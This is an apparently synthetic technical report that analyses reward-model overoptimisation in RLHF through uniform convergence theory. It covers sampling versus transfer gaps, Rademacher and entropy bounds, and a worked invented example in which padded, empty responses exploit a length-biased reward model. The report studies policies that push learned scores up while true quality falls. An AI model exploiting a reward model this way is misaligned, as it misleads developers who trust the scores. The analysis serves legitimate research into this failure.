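# Whether uniform convergence bounds explain how learned reward models fail under policy optimisation

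## How a reward model is trained, optimised against and found wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training language models on people's judgements about which outputs are better. A reward model is a function that scores a response to a given prompt. Developers train it to predict which of two responses people prefer. The policy is the language model itself, treated as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Developers adjust it until its responses earn high scores. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) trace the idea to revealed preference theory in economics, which infers what people want from what they choose. They credit a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues with popularising the now-standard procedure.

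The reward model's score stands in for the true reward, the quality that the model should predict. When developers optimise a policy hard for high scores, the scores can keep rising after the true reward has begun to fall. A reward model is a function fitted to a finite sample, and uniform convergence theory bounds the difference between such a function's error on its sample and its error on the distribution that produced the sample. The question is how much of the failure under optimisation comes from that difference. Answering it requires distinguishing the data used to train the reward model from the data it scores later.

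### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the standard pipeline into four stages: supervised fine-tuning, generation of preference data, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a pretrained language model on example answers. The resulting model is usually the reference policy, π₀, which is the policy before optimisation. For each prompt, developers then collect two responses, often by sampling both from the reference policy, and an annotator marks the better one. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response make up a preference pair.

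The rejected response in a preference pair can come from the same policy as the chosen one, an earlier checkpoint, a deliberately adversarial generator or a human writer (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*). If every rejected response is obviously bad, the pairs carry information about format and refusals but little about subtle truthfulness. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes preference data as noisy and often based on the verdicts of other language models.

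To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a latent reward r(x, y), and that only the difference between two rewards affects the choice:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Equal rewards give even odds, a difference of 1 gives a probability of 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) places this in a wider class of random utility models, in which an annotator perceives each latent reward with some noise and picks whichever looks larger; the sigmoid σ corresponds to noise with a Gumbel distribution. Training then chooses the parameters of the reward model to minimise, on average over the pairs, the loss

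ℓ = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

This is logistic regression on differences of scores. A pair adds 0.13 to the total loss if the chosen response scores 2 points higher, 0.69 if the two responses tie, and 2.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points lower. Training therefore heavily penalises confident mistakes on the collected pairs, but it does not penalise mistakes about kinds of response that no pair contains.

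The loss also does not determine the zero of the scale. Zhao proves that adding any quantity c(x) that depends only on the prompt leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, because c(x) cancels in the difference between scores. Comparing scores with true rewards, rather than comparing orderings, therefore requires a convention for the zero.

### Moving the policy towards high scores

Best-of-n sampling leaves the weights of the language model alone. For each prompt it draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, and in its usual form maximises

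J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where y comes from the policy π. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected value of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely produces. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away.

For a fixed prompt this problem has an exact solution, which Zhao derives with a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint that probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y | x) to zero gives

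r(x, y) − β(log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Hence the log ratio equals r(x, y)/β plus a constant, and the best policy is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

with Z(x) a normalising factor. The optimum is the reference policy with its probabilities tilted towards high scores. A large β keeps the tilt gentle; as β approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring responses that the reference policy can produce at all. Nobody can enumerate every response a language model might give, so in practice policy-gradient algorithms only approximate this solution.

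Best-of-n moves the policy by an amount that one can compute in advance. Let u be the share of reference responses that score below a given response. Selecting the best of n multiplies the probability density of that response by n·uⁿ⁻¹, since the other n − 1 draws must all score lower. Under this new density the average of log u is −1/n, so the KL divergence comes to log n + (n − 1)(−1/n), or

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

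provided that scores do not tie. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use this formula to put best-of-n on the same axis as reinforcement learning. The divergence grows slowly, reaching only 5.9 nats (units of natural logarithm) at n = 1,000, although by then a response from the top thousandth of the reference policy has become the normal output.

### Where learned reward models still do the work

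Developers in 2026 often reserve learned reward models for tasks that no program can check. Mathematics and coding mostly get automatic rewards, because a checker can compare the answer with a known solution (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026). The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that its coding model's reinforcement learning stage uses only automatic rewards, because every prompt in the data allows such a check.

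Open-ended quality has no equivalent, and practice varies. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) run eight training stages and leave optimisation against a learned Bradley–Terry reward model until last, because they consider its reward the most exposed to gaming and want to limit the policy's time on it. That stage raised the policy's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%. But when they tried prompts from a harder preference dataset, the reward model could not score the answers reliably, and reward crept up while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. *GLM-5* (2026) combines fixed rules, trained scoring models and language models that write out an evaluation, and describes the scoring models as low in variance but easier to exploit. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) takes its reward for uncheckable tasks from a reasoning model trained on preference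 pairs with much the same loss as above.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces scalar reward models entirely with a language model that grades responses against written rubrics. This grader is still a learned function that relies on limited human annotation, so the general problem remains, though the Bradley–Terry mathematics no longer describes the grader directly.

### Overoptimisation, and an invented example

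Gao and colleagues use "overoptimisation" to mean optimising against a learned model so far that it begins to harm the true objective. In this report, the term means that the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward falls. It excludes the milder and very common case in which the score overstates the true reward but both are still rising.

An early case comes from Atari games, where the game score is the true reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The reward the model assigned to the agent rose steadily while the agent's game score plummeted. Language tasks have no built-in score, and human labels are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators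 and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When they optimised against the smaller models, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, the gold score rose and then fell.

An invented example makes the mechanism easy to compute. Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary response with probability 0.999 and a padded response, long and empty, with probability 0.001. Ordinary responses have true rewards spread uniformly between 0.3 and 0.7, and the reward model scores them exactly right. Padded responses have a true reward of 0, but the reward model scores them at 1. In Zhao's account of how such an error could arise, annotators often prefer detailed answers because the terse ones omit important qualifications, and the reward model learns to predict preference from length.

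This is an excellent reward model by the usual measures. It puts two independent responses from the reference policy in the wrong order only when exactly one is padded, which has probability 2 × 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.2%, so its pairwise accuracy is about 99.8%. Its squared error is 1 on padded responses and 0 on all others, so its mean squared error is 0.001.

Now apply best-of-n. If even one of the n draws is padded, it wins, and the true reward is 0. The chance that none is padded is 0.999ⁿ, and in that case the winner is the largest of n uniform draws, with an average of 0.3 + 0.4n/(n + 1). The expected true reward is the product:

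0.999ⁿ × (0.3 + 0.4n/(n + 1)).

| n | Expected score | Expected true reward | Chance that a padded response wins | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 25 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 2.5% | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 9.5% | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.26 | 63% | 5.9 |

The true reward peaks near 0.67 at about n = 25. Before the peak, an extra draw improves the best ordinary response by roughly 0.4/(n + 1)², which outweighs the loss from the added one-in-a-thousand risk of a padded response. Past the peak, that improvement is close to zero, but each extra draw still carries the same risk. As n grows without limit, the score tends to 1 and the true reward tends to 0.

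A KL penalty delays the same outcome but does not prevent it. In the exact solution above, the tilt multiplies the probability of a padded response by e^(1/β) before normalisation, and that of the best ordinary response by e^(0.7/β). With β = 0.2, padded responses make up 1% of the optimised policy's output and the expected true reward is 0.56. At β = 0.1 their share is 7.6% and the expected true reward is still about 0.56. At β = 0.05 their share rises to 76% and the expected true reward falls to 0.15, while the expected score reaches 0.92. The example understates the problem in one respect, because real reward models also err on ordinary responses.

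### Splitting the gap

Three sets of data are in play. The training sample S consists of the preference pairs that developers actually collected. The training distribution P is the distribution of prompts and responses from which those pairs came. The policy distribution Q is the distribution of prompts and responses that the optimised policy produces. Write L(S), L(P) and L(Q) for the reward model's average error on each, using one measure of error throughout, such as squared error against the true reward. Then

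L(Q) − L(S) = [L(P) − L(S)] + [L(Q) − L(P)].

The first bracket is the sampling gap and the second is the transfer gap. The equation is an identity because L(P) cancels, so it holds for any reward model, measure of error and pair of distributions, but it predicts nothing by itself. It is useful because the two brackets call for different mathematics. Zhao likewise writes the error on Q as the error on P plus a term for the change in distribution, and observes that classical generalisation theory controls only the difference between the error on a sample from P and the error on P itself.

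In this example, the transfer gap can be much larger than the sampling gap. Suppose developers collect 500 pairs, or 1,000 responses, from the reference policy. With probability 0.37, the sample contains no padded responses. The error is then 0 on the sample, 0.001 on the training distribution and 0.632 on the best-of-1,000 policy. The total gap of 0.632 is therefore a sampling gap of 0.001 plus a transfer gap of 0.631.

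The sampling gap may still be partly responsible here, because a larger sample would have contained padded responses and training might then have corrected their scores. A sampling gap that looks negligible on average can conceal an error that optimisation later magnifies several hundred times, and better data would shrink both gaps. But a bound on the average error under P, however tight, does not distinguish this error of 0.001 from one of the same size spread thinly over all responses, which best-of-n would barely amplify. A held-out test set has the same limitation. Gao and colleagues, for instance, reserved 10% of their 100,000 synthetic comparisons to measure validation loss. Such a set estimates L(P) directly, which settles most doubts about the sampling gap but leaves the transfer gap unmeasured. Bounds that relate L(Q) to L(P) need extra information about how far the policy has shifted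 its probability mass.

### Two separate i.i.d. questions

Textbook learning theory assumes that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). For reward models, whether the data are independent and whether they are identically distributed are questions that need separate answers.

A reward model's test data are the responses it has to score once the policy has changed. If these follow the training distribution, the test distribution Q equals the training distribution P and the transfer gap is zero. Optimisation works against this because its purpose is to make some responses more common than they were. Leike and colleagues remark that machine learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs from their training distribution, whereas a reward model has to be accurate on states that the agent has never visited.

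The other question is whether the training data are independent draws from one distribution. The standard theorems about the sampling gap require this, but it can fail even when the policy does not change, for example when one annotator with unusual preferences labels hundreds of the pairs. It also fails more systematically because, as Casper and colleagues note, developers in practice repeat the steps of RLHF or run them simultaneously, so later pairs come from a policy that earlier pairs helped to shape. Leike and colleagues recommend collecting feedback during training so that the reward model can adapt to the states the agent is currently visiting. This helps correct a mismatch between P and Q, but it tends to make the data in S less independent.

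In the padded-response example, best-of-1,000 sampling lowers the true reward to 0.26 even when the training pairs are independent. Dependence among the training data may worsen overoptimisation, but it is not required for overoptimisation to occur.

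## What Glivenko–Cantelli, Donsker, covering-number and Rademacher results guarantee

If developers fix a function before sampling the data, the law of large numbers implies that its sampling gap shrinks to zero as the sample grows. Hoeffding's inequality gives a finite-sample version. If a reward model's loss on a preference pair always lies in an interval of width 1, the average loss over m independent pairs falls more than t below the expected loss with probability at most exp(−2mt²). With 10,000 pairs, the shortfall is below about 0.012 with 95% confidence. The bound applies to held-out test sets because developers choose the reward model before they look at the held-out pairs.

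Training pairs are different because training searches a class of functions for one with a low average loss on those pairs, which favours functions whose sample average happens to lie below their expectation. If 1,000 reward models each rank responses by tossing coins, any one of them will rank about 50 of 100 pairs correctly, but the best will usually rank about 66 correctly. The law of large numbers holds for each model separately, yet the best model's accuracy on the sample is about 16 percentage points above its expected accuracy of 50%.

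Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, note that Bernoulli's theorem covers the convergence of one event's frequency to its probability, but in many applications people judge a whole class of events from a single sample. Simultaneous convergence can fail even for simple classes, such as the class of all open subsets of the interval from 0 to 1. For any sample, however large, some open set of arbitrarily small total length contains every point, so its frequency in the sample is 1 and its probability is nearly 0. A reward model that could memorise the winner of every collected pair would fail in the same way.

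Write Pf for the expectation of a function f under the training distribution P, and P_m f for its average over m draws from P. Uniform convergence concerns the largest deviation in the class F:

sup over f in F of |P_m f − Pf|.

If this supremum is below t, the deviation is below t for whichever function training returns, however training chose it. Suppose that r̂ minimises the training loss and r* is the best model in the class. Writing L(S, r) and L(P, r) for the loss of r on the sample and on the training distribution,

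L(P, r̂) − L(P, r*) = [L(P, r̂) − L(S, r̂)] + [L(S, r̂) − L(S, r*)] + [L(S, r*) − L(P, r*)].

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because r̂ has the lowest training loss. The last bracket involves a function that does not depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality is enough to bound it. Only the first bracket needs uniform convergence.

### Glivenko–Cantelli and Donsker classes

Glivenko and Cantelli proved the oldest uniform result in 1933, showing that the share of a sample lying below a threshold converges to the true probability for all thresholds at once. *Empirical Processes* (Wellner, 2005) gives the modern definition, in which a class F is P-Glivenko–Cantelli if the supremum above converges to zero almost surely as m grows. The name includes P because a class can have the property for one distribution and lack it for another.

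The simplest proof reduces the uniform statement to finitely many ordinary ones. A bracket is a pair of functions l ≤ u together with every f in the class that lies between them. Suppose that for any ε, finitely many brackets with P(u − l) ≤ ε cover the class. Then for an f in the bracket [l, u],

P_m f − Pf ≤ P_m u − Pf ≤ (P_m u − Pu) + ε,

and the same argument with l handles deviations in the other direction. The law of large numbers applies to each of the finitely many l and u, so the largest deviation is eventually below about ε. A linear reward model with a fixed number of features passes this test whenever its features have finite average length, because a small change in the weights changes the loss only slightly.

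The bracketing condition is sufficient but not necessary for a class to be P-Glivenko–Cantelli. The chapter *Glivenko-Cantelli Theorems* by van der Vaart and Wellner (1996) also contains a theorem based on covering numbers. The covering number N(ε) is the smallest number of functions needed for every function in the class to lie within ε of one of them, where distance is the root-mean-square difference on the sample. Its logarithm is the entropy. Under mild technical conditions, a class F is P-Glivenko–Cantelli exactly when its expected entropy, after truncating large function values, grows more slowly than m and its envelope, H(z) = sup |f(z)| over f in F, has a finite expectation under P.

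The envelope condition excludes classes in which a few extreme observations dominate the average. For example, the logistic loss of a linear model with weight vector w, on a pair whose feature difference is z, is at most log 2 + ‖w‖·‖z‖. If ‖w‖ is at most 1, then log 2 + ‖z‖ is an envelope, and its expectation is finite whenever the mean of ‖z‖ is finite.

The Glivenko–Cantelli property alone gives no rate. For one function with finite variance, the central limit theorem gives a rate, since √m(P_m f − Pf) approaches a normal distribution. A class is P-Donsker if these rescaled deviations converge jointly over the whole class to a Gaussian process with continuous paths, called the P-Brownian bridge. Donsker proved this for thresholds in 1952. A standard sufficient condition is that the class has an envelope H with a finite second moment, PH² < ∞, and a finite entropy integral, which a later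 subsection derives. For the linear model, the moment condition is that the average of ‖z‖² is finite.

The largest deviation over a Donsker class is of order 1/√m, the same order as for a single function. Also, with high probability, every pair of functions that are close under P have close rescaled deviations. Statisticians use this to replace an estimated function by its limit in a formula, although splitting the sample can achieve the same without a Donsker condition.

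*Uniform and Universal Glivenko-Cantelli Classes* (Dudley, Giné and Zinn, 1991) gives an example of a class that is Glivenko–Cantelli but not Donsker. Let e₂, e₃, … be independent functions that equal +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let f_k = e_k/√(log k). The functions f_k shrink towards zero as k grows, so the class is Glivenko–Cantelli. But the rescaled deviation of f_k behaves like a standard normal variable divided by √(log k). Since the largest of K independent standard normals is around √(2 log K), some functions arbitrarily late in the sequence still deviate by about √2. The limiting process is therefore not continuous near zero, and the class is not Donsker.

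### A bound at a finite sample size

Limits do not tell a developer how far off a model trained on 90,000 pairs might be. Rademacher complexity gives a bound at a fixed m. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, develop the method for general losses. The proof below follows theirs, specialised to a linear reward model r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y), where φ is a vector of features. Write zᵢ for the features of the chosen response in pair i minus those of the rejected one. The loss on the pair is then ℓ(w·zᵢ), with ℓ(t) = log(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Restrict both ‖w‖ and ‖zᵢ‖ to at most 1. The quantity to control is

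Δ = sup over w of [L(P, w) − L(S, w)].

**Bounded differences.** Since w·z lies between −1 and 1, the loss lies between log(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.313 and log(1 + e) = 1.313, an interval of width exactly 1. Replacing one pair in the sample therefore changes Δ by at most 1/m. McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's from averages to any function of independent variables that no single variable can change much. It gives

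Pr(Δ ≥ EΔ + t) ≤ exp(−2mt²).

So with probability at least 1 − δ, Δ exceeds its own expectation by no more than √(ln(1/δ)/2m).

**Symmetrisation.** To bound EΔ, imagine a second sample z′₁, …, z′_m from P, which nobody has to collect. The expected loss L(P, w) is the expectation of the average loss on this second sample. Taking the expectation outside the supremum can only increase the result, so

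EΔ ≤ E sup over w of (1/m) Σ [ℓ(w·z′ᵢ) − ℓ(w·zᵢ)].

Because zᵢ and z′ᵢ have the same distribution, swapping them leaves the expectation as it was. But a swap reverses the sign of the i-th term. One can therefore multiply each term by an independent random sign sᵢ, +1 or −1 with even odds, without changing the expectation. Splitting the sum into its two halves then gives EΔ ≤ 2R, where

R = E sup over w of (1/m) Σ sᵢ ℓ(w·zᵢ)

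is the Rademacher complexity of the losses. It is large when, for most patterns of random signs, some w has high losses where the signs are positive and low losses where they are negative. A class that can match pure noise so well can also match the noise in preference labels. (Bartlett and Mendelson put the factor 2 inside their definition and take absolute values.)

**Contraction.** The loss ℓ never changes faster than its argument, since its slope lies between −1 and 0. That allows one to drop it. Hold every sign but the last fixed and write A(w) for the other terms. Averaging over the last sign gives

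½ sup over w, v of [A(w) + A(v) + ℓ(w·z) − ℓ(v·z)] ≤ ½ sup over w, v of [A(w) + A(v) + |w·z − v·z|].

Swapping w and v leaves A(w) + A(v) unchanged, so we can drop the absolute value bars. The right-hand side is then what we would get with w·z in place of ℓ(w·z). Repeating the argument for every sign shows that R is at most the Rademacher complexity of the linear functions.

That last complexity has an explicit bound. The w of norm at most 1 that maximises w·u points in the direction of u, so the supremum equals the length of (1/m) Σ sᵢzᵢ. The expected squared length is Σ‖zᵢ‖²/m², because the cross terms have independent signs and average to zero. This is at most 1/m, so the expected length is at most 1/√m. The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every w in the class satisfies

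L(P, w) ≤ L(S, w) + 2/√m + √(ln(1/δ)/2m).

### Ninety thousand comparisons

Gao and colleagues kept 90,000 synthetic comparisons for training. With m = 90,000, √m is 300, so the first term is 2/300 = 0.0067, and the second is 0.0041 at 95% confidence. The expected loss of every linear model in the class is therefore at most about 0.011 nats above its training loss. For comparison, a model that gives both responses the same score has a loss of 0.693 nats per pair.

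Part of that figure comes from a simplification in the proof. The steepest slope of the loss between −1 and 1 is 0.73, and using that value in the contraction step lowers the total to about 0.009. Bartlett and Mendelson's general theorem covers many more kinds of loss but has looser constants, and it gives 0.031 here. The bound shrinks like 1/√m whatever the constants, so reducing 0.011 to 0.001 would take about 10 million comparisons.

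The bound does not depend on the number of features, so it is the same for a model with a million features as for one with ten, as long as both norms stay below 1. But if rewards can differ by at most 1, the Bradley–Terry model can never predict a preference with more than 73% confidence. Allowing weights of norm 3 raises that limit to 95%, but it also triples both terms of the bound, giving 0.032. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) analyses linear reward models in which each response's features have norm at most 1. The difference between two responses' features can then have a norm of up to 2, which doubles the first term.

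Pairwise accuracy behaves less well than the logistic loss, because an arbitrarily small change in w can reverse a ranking. Vapnik and Chervonenkis count how many different subsets of a sample of size m the events in a class can pick out. They call the maximum over samples the growth function and prove that it either equals 2ᵐ for every m or grows no faster than a power of m. In the second case uniform convergence holds for every distribution, and the chance of a deviation above ε is at most

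4 · (growth function at 2m) · exp(−ε²m/8).

For a linear model with d features, the wrongly ranked pairs form a half-space, and the growth function at 2m is at most (2m)ᵈ + 1. With 90,000 comparisons and 10 features, the error rate on the training pairs is within about 0.11 of the error rate under P, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 features, the same formula gives a deviation above 1, which is uninformative because error rates always lie between 0 and 1.

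### Covering numbers and the entropy integral

The linear calculation worked because the supremum had a closed form. For most classes it has none, but covering numbers can be used to bound it. If a function f has root-mean-square value s on a fixed sample, its random-sign average (1/m) Σ sᵢf(zᵢ) has standard deviation s/√m. The largest of N such averages has an expectation of at most s√(2 log N/m). An infinite class has no finite N, but one can round every function to the nearest member of an ε-cover. A single cover forces a poor compromise, because making it finer reduces the rounding error but increases N.

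Kolmogorov's chaining method avoids this by using covers at all scales 1, ½, ¼ and so on. It writes each function as a sum of small steps, from its nearest neighbour in one cover to its nearest neighbour in the next. Steps at scale ε have length of about ε, and there are at most N(ε)² different ones. They contribute an amount of order ε√(log N(ε)/m). Adding the contributions over the scales gives Dudley's entropy integral:

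R ≤ (C/√m) · ∫₀¹ √(log N(ε)) dε,

for a class of functions with values between −1 and 1 that contains zero, where C is a universal constant.

The constants make this a tool for rates more than for numbers. The lecture notes *Kolmogorov’s chaining method. Dudley’s entropy integral* prove a version with C = 2^(9/2), about 22.6, using packing numbers, which count functions at mutual distance greater than ε and are almost the same thing. For a linear model with 1,000 features, the packing number is at most (3/ε)^1000. With 90,000 comparisons the integral term then comes to about 3.4, although a random-sign average of functions bounded by 1 can never exceed 1. The direct calculation gave 1/300. (Nika and colleagues also use the phrase "covering number", but for a quantity that they compute from the covariance matrix of the feature differences.)

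The integral clearly shows how the richness of the class affects the deviation. Suppose the entropy log N(ε) grows like (1/ε)^p as ε shrinks, so the integrand is ε^(−p/2). If p is below 2, the integral converges to 2/(2 − p) and the deviation is of order 1/√m. If this entropy bound holds under every distribution and the envelope has a finite second moment, the class is also Donsker.

If p is above 2, the integral diverges at zero, because the finest covers contain too many functions. One has to stop the chain at some scale α and accept a rounding error of that size. The bound becomes, up to constants,

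α + (1/√m) · α^(1 − p/2).

The two terms balance at α = m^(−1/p), so the deviation is of order m^(−1/p). Bartlett and Mendelson state the corresponding rates in terms of the fat-shattering dimension, which counts the points on which a class can produce every pattern of high and low values with a margin of ε. At p = 2, their bound is 1/√m times a logarithmic factor. *Rademacher Averages and Phase Transitions in Glivenko–Cantelli Classes* (Mendelson, 2002) describes the change at p = 2 as a phase transition that appears in covering numbers, Rademacher averages and estimates of the necessary sample size.

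| Entropy exponent p | Order of the deviation | Value at m = 90,000, without constants | Growth in data that halves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | m^(−1/2) | 0.003 | 4 times |
| 4 | m^(−1/4) | 0.058 | 16 times |
| 10 | m^(−1/10) | 0.32 | 1,024 times |

Tighter proofs cannot always remove the slow rates. An example is the class of functions on a d-dimensional cube whose values at any two inputs differ by no more than the distance between them. Its entropy grows like (1/ε)^d, so p equals d. The class includes the distance from an input to the nearest sample point. This function is zero on the whole sample, but if the sample comes from the uniform distribution, its expectation is of order m^(−1/d), the typical gap between sample points. No theorem could therefore guarantee faster convergence for this class when d is above 2. A reward model that could be any such function of ten features would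 have a large sampling gap even with a great deal of data. Whether neural reward models have the same problem depends on how large their function class is.

### What the theorems hold fixed

The proof of the Rademacher bound swaps zᵢ and z′ᵢ, which requires the expectation to be over the distribution that produced the sample. If the second sample came from the policy distribution Q, the two would not be interchangeable and the proof could not introduce the random signs. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's proof relies on the same assumption when it splits one long sample into two halves and permutes its members.

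The class is also fixed. Developers must choose it, along with the loss and the norm limits, without looking at the sample, and it must contain every function that training could have returned. If they try several architectures and keep the one that fits the training pairs best, the relevant class is the union of the function classes of all those architectures.

Independence matters more than identical distributions. Dudley and colleagues prove a version for independent observations that can each come from a different distribution. For suitable classes, the sample average then tracks the average of those distributions. The swap still works because each z′ᵢ only needs the same distribution as the observation it is swapped with. If half of the comparisons come from the reference policy and half from an optimised one, the linear bound of 0.011 applies to the even mixture of the two sources,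 but not to either source alone.

Another example in Dudley and colleagues shows how much the choice of P matters. The distribution is uniform on the unit square, and the class contains every measurable set that lies within a single horizontal line. Each such set has area zero, and with probability 1 no two sample points share a line, so the largest deviation in the class is exactly 1/m, a rate that few classes beat. Convergence fails if the distribution is instead concentrated on one horizontal line. The class contains every finite subset of that line, including the sample itself, which has frequency 1 and probability 0, so the largest deviation is 1 at every sample size. The class converged quickly under the uniform distribution only because that distribution spread the sample points over different lines.

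### Why convergence at a common rate for all distributions does not help

A class is uniform Glivenko–Cantelli if for every ε there is a sample size m₀, the same for all distributions P, such that for any m ≥ m₀ the chance that the largest deviation exceeds ε is below ε. Alon, Ben-David and colleagues describe the close link between such distribution-free laws and learnability in Valiant's PAC model, a theory of which function classes can be learned from examples whatever the examples' distribution.

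Dudley and colleagues show that, under a technical measurability condition, a class has the uniform Glivenko–Cantelli property exactly when its functions are uniformly bounded, up to an additive constant for each, and its entropy on the worst possible sample of size m grows more slowly than m. The class of all subsets of a countably infinite set lacks this property. Empirical frequencies converge uniformly over the class for each fixed distribution, but a distribution spread evenly over a billion points needs far more data than one spread over ten. An integrable envelope is also too weak a condition when the distribution can be anything. *Universal Donsker Classes and Metric Entropy* (Dudley, 1987) proves that a class with the Donsker property for every distribution must be uniformly bounded up to additive constants.

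The linear class above passes the test as long as every feature difference has norm at most 1, because the bound of 0.011 used nothing else about P. It is tempting to conclude that the bound therefore covers the policy distribution too, since Q is one of the distributions to which it applies. But substituting Q for P in the definition changes both places where P occurs. The definition then concerns |Q_m f − Qf|, where Q_m is the average over m draws from Q. Developers who trained on P do not have those draws. They have P_m, and for P_m the triangle inequality gives

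sup |P_m f − Qf| ≥ sup |Pf − Qf| − sup |P_m f − Pf|.

The last term goes to zero at the common rate, but the term before it does not depend on m. More comparisons from P therefore bring the deviation closer to sup |Pf − Qf|, which can be large. Uniform Glivenko–Cantelli classes are useful in practice because, if developers collect 90,000 new comparisons from Q and retrain, they know in advance that the bound for Q will again be 0.011, without studying Q.

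### The padded responses again

The linear class can represent the invented example of padded responses. Each response has two features. For an ordinary response with true reward q between 0.3 and 0.7, the first feature is 2(q − 0.5) and the second is 0. For a padded response, the first is 0 and the second is 0.8. Weights of (0.5, −0.625) then reproduce the true reward up to a constant of 0.5, which cancels in every comparison. Weights of (0.5, +0.625) reproduce, up to the same constant, the faulty reward model, which scores padded responses at 1 instead of 0. Both weight vectors have norm 0.80, and the feature vectors of any two responses are at most 0.90 apart. The class therefore contains both the true reward and the faulty model, and the 0.011 bound applies to both.

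The faulty model and the true reward are almost indistinguishable under the training distribution because they disagree only on pairs with exactly one padded response, which make up 0.2% of the total. If annotators choose according to the true reward, the faulty model's expected loss on those pairs is about 0.12 nats higher than the true reward's. Averaged over all pairs, the difference is 0.00024 nats, about one forty-fourth of the bound. Reducing the bound below that difference would take at least about 170 million comparisons.

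If the policy now produces only padded responses, its KL divergence from the reference policy is 6.9 nats. The faulty model gives each of these responses a score of 1, although the true reward is 0, and ranks each above any ordinary response. When annotators compare the policy's outputs with ordinary responses, the model's expected loss is 0.78 nats, worse than the 0.693 of a coin toss. The bound of 0.011 still holds under P. New comparisons would reveal the error only if they paired padded responses with ordinary ones, because any two padded responses have equal scores under either set of weights.

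The uniform bound is pessimistic about training in one respect. Among 90,000 pairs, about 180 would contain exactly one padded response, and the combined log-likelihood of those pairs would in expectation be about 22 nats higher under the correct weights than under the faulty ones. Minimising the training loss would therefore almost certainly rule out the faulty weights, provided the labels followed the true reward. This depends on how often the reference policy pads its responses. If it padded one response in a million, all 180,000 responses in the sample would be ordinary with probability 0.84, and the two sets of weights would then have exactly the same training loss.

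## How informative the bounds are for neural reward models

For the linear class in the previous section, the sampling gap was at most about 0.011 nats. Neural reward models come from far larger classes. The crudest measure of a class's size is its number of adjustable parameters, d, which gives bounds of order √(d/m) for m comparisons. With 3 million parameters, a tiny network by current standards, and 90,000 comparisons, √(d/m) is about 5.8. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous. It would also hold for a model that memorised its training pairs and guessed on everything else.

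A bound can be vacuous even when the sampling gap is small. Gao and colleagues' experiments give reason to suspect that the bounds are loose, since the larger reward models withstood optimisation better than the smaller ones.

### Networks that fit random labels

The first clear evidence that the bounds were loose came from image classifiers. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and then trained them again with every label replaced by a random one. A network with 1.6 million parameters fitted both sets of labels perfectly. Without regularisation, its test accuracy was 85.75% with the true labels and 9.78% (chance level) with the random ones.

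The gap between training and test accuracy was therefore about 14 percentage points with the true labels and 90 with random labels, although the architecture, images and training procedure were the same. A bound that depends only on the function class, the inputs and the sample size has the same value in both cases. It must be at least 90 points to be valid for the random labels, so it cannot explain a gap of 14. A class that can match any pattern of random signs has a Rademacher complexity of about 1, the maximum.

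Regularisation, meaning any device that discourages complicated solutions, did little to stop networks from fitting random labels. On ImageNet, a network trained on a million random labels from 1,000 categories reached 95.2% training accuracy without regularisers and about 90% with them. There were exceptions, such as an older architecture that failed to fit random labels once the researchers penalised large weights.

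In theory, a large enough neural reward model can fit any set of preference labels. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2N + k parameters can give any labels to any N distinct inputs with k features. A dataset of 90,000 preference pairs contains 180,000 responses. If these are all distinct and each has 1,000 features, a network with 361,000 parameters can score every preferred response at 1 and every rejected response at 0, whatever the annotators chose.

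If gradient descent reaches only a small, simple part of the class, that part must depend on the data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if the part were simple and the same for all labels, training on random labels would have produced a high training error, which it did not.

### A case where uniform convergence cannot work

After 2016, many theorists tried to bound the gap using properties of the trained network, especially the size of its weights. This works well for linear models, as the previous section showed, and *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) applies the same argument to a model of individual people's preferences. For deep networks, the corresponding bounds multiply together the norms of each layer's weights.

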